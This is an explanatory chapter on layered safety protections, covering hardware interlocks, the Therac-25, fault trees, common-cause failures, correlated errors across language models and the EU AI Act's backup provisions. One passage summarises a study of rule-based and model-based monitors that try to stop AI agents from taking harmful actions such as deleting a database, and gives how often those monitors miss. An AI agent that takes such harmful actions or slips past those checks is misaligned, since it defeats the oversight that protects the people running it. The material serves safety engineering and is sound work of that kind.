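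The final plan in July 1987 included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The earlier software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a massive overdose. AECL also added an independent turntable sensor and an interlock that kept the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong position. FDA official Ed Miller wrote that he could not be certain every software fault had been found, but was confident that the added protections would prevent catastrophic results.

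In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents involving that machine, Leveson (2017) said that software still often replaces standard hardware backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. Where the hardware remains, software often controls it.

### Other hardware limits and their dependence on firmware

A designer can check whether a protection is independent by tracing the path from the measured quantity to the final action. If any step requires firmware (software stored in a device), a firmware fault can defeat the protection.

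| Quantity | Works without firmware | Usually needs firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | thermal fuse, bimetal switch | sensor read by a controller |
| Pressure | spring-loaded relief valve | sensor that makes a controller open a valve |
| Position | mechanical stop | joint limit in a robot's program |
| Current | fuse, magnetic circuit breaker | current limit in a motor drive |
| Torque | slipping clutch | torque limit in a robot controller |
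| Power to a motor | hardwired torque-removal circuit | stop command sent to a motion controller |
| Time since the last signal | separate watchdog timer | one program monitoring another |
| Chip temperature | emergency shutdown circuit | fan control and some forms of slowing down |

A relief valve opens when gas pushes on it harder than a spring holds it shut. If the gas pushes on an area of 2 square centimetres and the spring pushes back with 200 newtons, the valve opens at 10 bar above the surrounding pressure. The valve must then release gas at least as fast as the process produces it, or the pressure will keep rising. It must also discharge to a safe place, which the English chemical reactor in Leveson's example lacked.

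A mechanical stop is a solid block that keeps a moving part from going too far. It has to absorb the part's kinetic energy, which quadruples when the speed doubles. It works whatever command the part receives, but it cannot protect a person standing within the part's permitted range.

Limiting a motor's current can limit its torque, because the two are roughly proportional in many electric motors. If a motor produces 0.1 newton-metres per amp, a limit of 5 amps holds its torque to 0.5 newton-metres. Ignoring friction, a 100 to 1 gearbox raises this to 50 newton-metres, enough to push with 100 newtons at the end of a half-metre arm. An ordinary fuse in the supply line enforces such a limit poorly, because fuses allow brief surges and a motor drive can turn a small supply current into a larger motor current at low speed. Drives therefore measure the motor current directly, usually with firmware.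 Even a perfect torque limit does not bound the force of an impact, which also depends on the arm's speed and mass.

### Removing a robot's torque

Safe torque off, a function defined in the standard IEC 61800-5-2, prevents a drive from supplying the power a motor needs to produce torque. Many motors run on electronic drives, which switch transistors on and off in a precise pattern. The function blocks those switching signals, often through two separate channels, so the motor cannot produce torque regardless of the position the robot's model outputs. In a hardwired version, opening a guard door can remove the torque without using the robot's main program. Other versions receive the signal through a safety controller or a digital network, so they depend on firmware that the manufacturer must develop and test to a higher standard.

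Removing torque from a robot arm does not brake it, so the arm can coast if it is moving or fall if it is raised. Many robots therefore have spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds open, so the brakes close when power is lost.

Alternatively, the drive can slow the arm before removing the torque. An arm tip moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.25 metres if the drive slows it evenly to a stop in half a second. But if a faulty controller keeps the arm at full speed for that half second, the tip travels 0.5 metres before the torque is removed, and some distance afterwards. The guard has to be far enough away to allow for this longer distance.

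ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, had a major revision in 2025. It allows some safety functions to depend on firmware, but requires the parts that perform them to meet specified levels of reliability. This is a reasonable compromise, since a purely mechanical device can rarely slow a robot when a person approaches and let it speed up when they leave.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project with Hitachi that used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm to move a workpiece without hitting a worker who entered its space. The researchers surrounded the learned planner with checks and protective measures that they called an AI Safety Envelope, following an approach in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share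 that ended safely, and the combination increased it more than any single measure did.

The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS considered the lost productivity acceptable, but the project summary gives no rates for either effect. The tests ran entirely in software, so they provide no evidence about physical protections. A factory would still need something like safe torque off and spring-applied brakes in case the envelope failed. The envelope could make those hardware stops rarer by correcting the planner earlier.

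### Watchdog timers and overheating processors

A watchdog timer counts down and acts when it reaches zero, unless a program restarts the count in time. In the toaster, a separate timer could keep the heater's relay closed only while the main program sends a pulse every tenth of a second. If the program hangs, the pulses stop and the relay opens. A timer on the chip that runs the main program is cheaper, but it may share the chip's clock or power supply and fail with it.

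Like other health checks, the watchdog doesn't detect wrong decisions. Programmers can also defeat it by accident. If a small background routine sends the pulses, they may continue after the code that controls toasting has stopped, so the pulses should depend on evidence that the important steps have finished. If the watchdog restarts the processor instead of cutting the power, the heater must stay off during the restart. The watchdog also can't open a relay whose contacts have stuck together, which is one reason to keep the thermal fuse.

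Processors that run learned models have thermal protections too. A hot processor typically slows down first to produce less heat, then shuts off if it reaches a higher temperature. The slowdown can involve hardware, firmware or both, while the shutdown usually has its own circuit.

These protections cover only the chip and not the equipment it controls. If an obstacle detector normally takes 50 milliseconds per image and its hot processor slows to a quarter of its normal speed, each image takes 200 milliseconds. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time instead of 1. High chip temperature is therefore a failure condition, and the system may need to switch to a backup that uses less computation. If the backup runs on the same processor, the final shutdown disables both. The machine's motors and heaters need a safe state that they reach without further commands.

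### When cutting the power is dangerous

The Therac-25's beam was easy to make safe because switching it off stopped the radiation, and staff could give a missed treatment later. Other machines cause harm when they lose power. An electromagnet drops the steel it is lifting, a ventilator stops helping a patient breathe, a pump stops cooling a reactor that still produces heat, and a car stops in traffic.

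Designers can often choose the position a part returns to when it loses power. A spring can close a fuel valve or open a cooling valve. A permanent magnet can hold a steel load, with electricity needed only to release it. A raised water tank can supply cooling by gravity for a while. If no unpowered state is safe, the system needs a second power supply or an independent backup controller, and an interlock should not cut off the main system and its backup at once.

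If a robot arm has pinned a worker against a table, the spring-applied brakes that lock its joints will keep the worker trapped. ISO 10218 therefore requires a way to move the arm without drive power in an emergency. The people nearby have to know how to use it.

### Nuisance trips and bypassed protections

Operators of the Therac-25 saw so many harmless malfunctions that they stopped treating them as warnings. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Leveson and Turner quote one operator's testimony that she was told in training about "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. For many types of fault, she could continue treatment by pressing a single key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Canadian regulators wanted dose-rate faults to end the treatment, but AECL at first only reduced the limit from five attempts to three.

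The same pressure leads people to bypass physical protections. A worker may tape down a door switch because the machine stops whenever the door rattles, or someone may replace a toaster's blown thermal fuse with a piece of wire. The toaster then works normally, perhaps for years, with no sign that its last protection is gone.

Learned controllers can increase this pressure by running closer to a limit. Suppose a toaster's resettable switch opens at 190 °C, and the peak temperature varies from cycle to cycle with a standard deviation of 10 °C. If fixed dial times give an average peak of 160 °C, about one cycle in 740 trips the switch. If a learned model raises the average to 170 °C for crisper toast, about one in 44 trips it. At four cycles a day, the switch would trip about every 11 days instead of twice a year. A software limit at a lower temperature could stop most of these cycles before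 they reach the switch's limit.

Removing the reason to bypass an interlock helps more than making the bypass harder. Under ISO 14119, a standard for interlocks on machine guards, designers should consider why someone might want to defeat them. If technicians have to watch a mechanism move while they adjust it, a mode that allows slow movement with the door open while they hold down a button is safer than an interlock they have to bypass. Coded switches, which an ordinary magnet can't trigger, can then deter the remaining attempts. Interlocks also need regular inspection, because a bypassed one sends the same "door closed" signal as a working one.

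### What hardware cannot limit

A wrong diagnosis, like the offensive reply in Kästner's email example, has no temperature or pressure for hardware to limit. A computer also uses about the same electricity to produce a harmful sentence as a helpful one. A physically one-way data link can prevent an AI system from sending commands to a factory, but the system can still give bad advice to people who read its reports.

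Some decisions do involve a measurable quantity, but its safe value depends on the person. A dose of insulin that one patient needs can be dangerous for another. A mechanical limit on a pump's speed can prevent an extreme overdose, but it has to allow the largest dose that any intended patient may need, and it cannot prevent an underdose. Therac-25 users reported faults that gave patients 10 to 30 percent less radiation than prescribed. The hardware shutdown for excessive pulses could not correct those underdoses or stop a normal dose aimed at the wrong part of the body.

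The nearest equivalent to an interlock for a learned diagnostic model is a rule that treatment cannot start until a doctor approves it. Software or a locked medicine cabinet can enforce this rule, but neither can make the doctor check the diagnosis before approving the treatment.

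## How much protection the layers add together

Any software check or physical limit can fail, so designers have to estimate how often all of a product's protections fail together. For the smart toaster, they can start with a fault tree, which works back from a fire to the combinations of events that could cause it.

### A fault tree for a toaster fire

Suppose the learned model sometimes sets a time long enough to start a fire if nothing cuts the heat. Each such setting is a dangerous demand. With no other protection, every dangerous demand causes a fire. With the software cap and the thermal fuse in place, a fire also requires the cap to fail and the fuse to stay closed. The fault tree joins these events with an AND gate because all of them must occur. It uses an OR gate where one event is enough, as with the cap, which fails if the program hangs or its clock stops.

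Let the model make 10 dangerous demands a year, and let the cap fail on 1 in 100 and the fuse on 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the numbers multiply:

10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001 fires a year

| Protections | Events needed for a fire | Fires per toaster per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | dangerous demand | 10 |
| Cap | dangerous demand, cap fails | 0.1 |
| Cap and fuse | dangerous demand, cap fails, fuse fails | 0.0001 |

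The last rate is one fire in 10,000 years of use, but a million such toasters would still cause about 100 fires a year.

A backup model acts earlier in the tree by reducing the number of dangerous demands. If a greasy lens causes half of these demands and the trigger catches 90% of that half, the dial takes over in 4.5 of the 10 cases. The other 5.5 lead to 0.000055 fires a year. The backup therefore nearly halves the fire rate, a much smaller reduction than the fuse's factor of a thousand.

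The tree also shows shorter routes to a fire. A minimal cut set is a group of events that together cause the harm, but would not if any one of them were missing. The table's last row is a minimal cut set of three events. Another has only two, the relay sticking shut and the fuse failing, because the cap has no effect on a stuck relay. If the relay sticks once in 100 years, this route adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 fires a year, which even a perfect model would not prevent.

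In a third route to fire, a crumb at the element may ignite after the cap fails but before the fuse has warmed up. If this happened in one of every 500 cap failures, it would cause 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 fires a year, twice as many as the route in the table. A removable crumb tray might help, but a better fuse would not.

Kästner's chapter *Planning for Mistakes* recommends either adding safeguards to make cut sets larger or removing an event from the fault tree. In his train example, the door could close on a passenger if the software that reads its pressure sensor crashes. If the door stays open whenever that software stops responding, the crash no longer contributes to the harm.

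### When one cause disables both layers

The rate of 0.0001 depends on the cap and the fuse failing independently. Suppose instead that 5% of the cap's failures also disable the fuse. Spilled water might hang the program and also bridge the fuse's terminals, for example. The cap fails 0.1 times a year, so these common-cause failures lead to

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 fires a year

The other 95% of the cap's failures add 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.000095. The total is about 0.0051, roughly 50 times the estimate that assumes the layers fail independently.

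This also changes which improvement is worth making. A fuse ten times more reliable would lower the rate only from 0.0051 to 0.0050. Moving the fuse away from the circuit board, so that half as many spills reach both, would roughly halve the rate.

The beta factor is the share of failures that disable both protections. Estimates for duplicated hardware usually lie between about 1% and 10%. These estimates rest partly on judgement because few products have enough recorded failures to measure the beta factor.

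### Failures that stay hidden until a test

A fuse that can no longer open conducts electricity just as a good one does. This is a dormant failure, and it remains until a test reveals it or the toaster overheats. Let λ be the rate of undetected failure per year and T the number of years between tests. At time t after a test, the chance that the fuse has failed is about λt. This chance rises steadily from zero to λT, so the average probability of failure on demand is

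PFD ≈ λT / 2

If a protection fails 0.002 times a year and is tested annually, the average probability that it won't work when needed is about 0.001. Testing it every ten years raises that to about 0.01. These figures use the approximation λT/2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests, which holds while λT is well below 1.

The fuse's figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore holds only if someone tests the fuse every year, which households don't do. If nobody tests it during a toaster's ten-year life, the independent estimate rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 fires a year.

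A second fuse in series helps, but less than multiplication suggests. Two untested fuses have an average chance of

(λT)² / 3 = 0.00013

of both having failed. This is slightly more than 0.01 × 0.01, because both are most likely to have failed late in the toaster's life. A beta factor of 5% adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, for a total of about 0.0006. The second fuse makes a failure about 16 times less likely instead of 75 times, and most of the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

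A full test destroys a one-use fuse, so manufacturers can only heat samples from a batch until they open, and designers can force the heater to stay on in a prototype. A technician can check the mounting of the fuse in a finished toaster and look for damage. Measuring the fuse's resistance confirms that it conducts, but a piece of wire in its place would give the same result.

Partial checks still have some value. If an annual inspection finds 60% of dormant failures and the rest go unnoticed for ten years, the average probability that the fuse has failed when it is needed is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0046. Replacing the fuse every five years without inspecting it gives 0.005. A resettable thermal switch is easier to maintain because a technician can trip and reset it.

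It takes many samples to show that fuses rarely fail. If n randomly chosen fuses all open correctly, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 samples without a failure. The fuse standard IEC 60691 uses 33 specimens, and even if all of them opened correctly, the result would only show that the rate is below about 9%. These specimens test the design, and the manufacturer has to show by other means that later batches match it.

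### Independently written programs that fail together

Software designers once hoped that programs written by separate teams from the same specification would fail independently. In N-version programming, a system runs all the programs and accepts the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

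Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, working separately, that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. They then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

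Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine also failed on all 323. Given their individual failure rates, these two programs would fail together about 0.3 times in a million if their failures were independent.

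Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a line, others forgot one of the two possible angles. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They did not think an ambiguous specification was to blame.

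The programmers were students and the task was small, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded only that N-version programming may still help, but less than a calculation based on independence predicts.

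Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs computed the circle through all three, which can be far too large if the points lie almost in a line.

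Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. The groups that failed still did so about 416 times on average, probably because at least two members shared a mistake, which voting couldn't correct.

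### The backup computer on Ariane 5

A backup with identical software is even worse, as the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket showed on 4 June 1996. Two identical computers, one in use and one on standby, measured the rocket's motion. Both ran the same software, which engineers had reused from the Ariane 4.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, a value related to horizontal speed exceeded 32,767, the largest number its 16-bit storage could hold. The older rocket had never reached that value at that stage because it gained horizontal speed more slowly. The standby computer shut down first, and the active one followed less than a tenth of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

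Shutting down a faulty computer and switching to its twin is a sensible response to a random hardware fault. The official inquiry criticised the designers for planning mainly for such faults. It also found that nobody had tested the measuring computers with a realistic Ariane 5 flight path, a test that could have exposed the error before launch. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off.

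### Correlated errors in language models

Language models from different companies also share many errors, even though they look more diverse than two identical computers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which found 97% agreement between two related models from Meta, also compared all pairs of 71 models on one test collection. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

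Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If one model is far too optimistic about an event, the other two probably are too.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much this limits voting. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The share depended on what the five programs had in common:

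| What the five programs shared | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Same model | 24% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Same style of instruction | 42% |
| None of these in particular | 44% |

Programs failed together even more consistently on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. There were about twice as many of these tests, which makes the same overlap look stronger in the researchers' statistic, so the real increase is probably smaller than it appears. The increase still matters for backups, because they have to work in the unusual conditions in which the primary fails.

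Measuring models in pairs can also miss part of the risk. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and every pair shares 4 wrong questions. The pairwise figures are the same whether all three models fail together on the same 4 questions or each pair shares a different 4 and the three never fail together.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. The factor of 2.5 is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems.

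### Which differences reduce shared failures

Training the same model again from a different random starting point adds little protection. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. When two judges differed only in their random starting point, their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge helped about as much as adding 0.11 of an independent judge.

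Choosing a backup model from another developer sometimes helps, but not reliably. In a fact-checking study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. A designer has to measure shared errors on the relevant inputs, because the models' names are poor evidence of how much their errors overlap.

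Adding a layer that uses a different method can give much more protection. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, examined checks meant to stop AI agents from taking harmful actions, such as deleting a database. A list of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and a language model missed 10.5%. Used together, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language models that each missed 10.5% had about half of their misses in common, so together they missed 5.2%, nearly five times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

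The rules differed enough from the models to add protection, but they also had to be good at the task. They missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set of cases from areas they were not written for. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the checks.

Layers are also less likely to fail together if they use different information. For example, the toaster's dial can still be used when the lens is greasy. A fuse uses both a different method and different information from the software. Designers still have to check what the layers share, such as power, wiring, maintenance staff or a mistaken assumption about how hot the toaster can safely get.

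### Testing the fallback as a whole

A reliable trigger and a reliable backup can still fail at the handover between them. Fault injection tests the whole chain by causing faults on purpose. For the toaster, the tests might include:

| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| Grease on the lens | the trigger selects the dial time |
| Model's answer delayed by more than two seconds | ordinary code selects the dial time |
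| Main program stopped with the heater on | the watchdog timer opens the relay |
| Relay bridged with a wire | the fuse opens before anything catches fire |

The last test destroys a fuse and perhaps a toaster, so it belongs in the laboratory.

Switching off the primary model is an easy test, but it shows little about whether the protections catch wrong answers, so testers also need to feed the system wrong answers that arrive on time and look plausible. The taxiing team at Collins Aerospace did this with badly trained networks, and the microgrid researchers used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage.

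The protections must also detect the fault, switch over and bring the process back under control before harm occurs. Suppose a data centre overheats six minutes after its cooling controller fails. If a health check runs every five minutes and the backup rules need three minutes to restore cooling, the response can take up to eight minutes. A test that checks only whether the rules took over would pass even if the computers overheated.

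By the same calculation as for the fuse samples, 300 successful handovers in a row support a failure rate below about 1%. This limit applies only to the kinds of fault the testers injected, in roughly the proportions they chose.

Regular rehearsals find faults that develop after release, and they are the best answer to Amazon's warning about untested backups. If a backup controller develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, the formula for dormant failures gives a 5% chance that it is broken when needed with yearly rehearsals. Weekly rehearsals reduce this to about 0.1%, provided they would reveal the fault. Rehearsals should run the backup under full load and include the return to the primary.

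### Safety integrity levels and systematic errors

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sets requirements for protections according to how much risk they must remove. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protection that is needed no more than once a year, the levels correspond to these average probabilities of failure on demand:

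| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The fuse's figure of 0.001 falls at the edge of SIL 2. The fuse has to act only about once in ten years, because the cap stops most dangerous demands. The cap has to act ten times a year, and for such frequent use the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

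Claiming a level requires more than a number in the right range. The standard limits the probability of random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. For systematic failures, such as a programming error, it prescribes methods of specification, design and testing that become stricter at higher levels. These methods suit a learned model poorly because nobody wrote its rules. The National Academies committee points out that a model's data serve as its specification, and that the data can never cover every combination of inputs.

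Failure figures for hardware also do not transfer to a learned model, because the model's errors depend on its inputs. A protection that fails on average once in 100 demands can still fail every time in a particular situation, as the train's obstacle detector does with wheelchair users. Suppose the toaster's cap fails only when someone runs two full cycles back to back. In a household that always does this, the cap stops none of the ten dangerous demands a year, and the estimated fire rate is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, a hundred times the average. The average also changes if people start toasting differently.

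Testing cannot easily close this gap at the reliability levels that critical systems require. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish such reliability, either for single programs or for groups of separately written ones. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand running at once. Experiments also cannot show that two programs fail independently at such low rates.

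A more cautious calculation assumes that the model always fails when a known failure condition holds, and estimates how often the condition occurs. If the lens is greasy on 3% of days, the model's chance of failure on those days is set to 1 in the tree, whatever its test accuracy. The result then depends on the trigger, the physical limits and how often the lens is greasy, which are easier to measure. The calculation still leaves out conditions that nobody has identified.

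The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun to adapt functional safety to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function, AI that can only affect one indirectly, and AI that cannot affect one because the designers have separated the two. A toaster whose fuse works regardless of the model is close to the last case, at least for overheating. The report gives only guidance, but the bodies have been developing a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to add requirements and worked examples.

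The National Academies committee also describes UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that calls for a safety case from developers, meaning a structured argument in which evidence supports every claim. For a backup, the claims might be that the trigger detects darkness, that the switch takes less than a second and that the backup does not use the camera. Readers can then challenge a weak claim instead of accepting or rejecting a single probability.

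### Backup plans in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Backups are therefore one way to comply, not a general obligation. The article does not specify a failure probability or how different a backup must be, so two copies of one model might count as redundancy even though they would make the same mistakes.

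The Act treats AI as high-risk in some uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. An ordinary smart toaster would probably fall outside these categories, but other product safety law applies to it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month.
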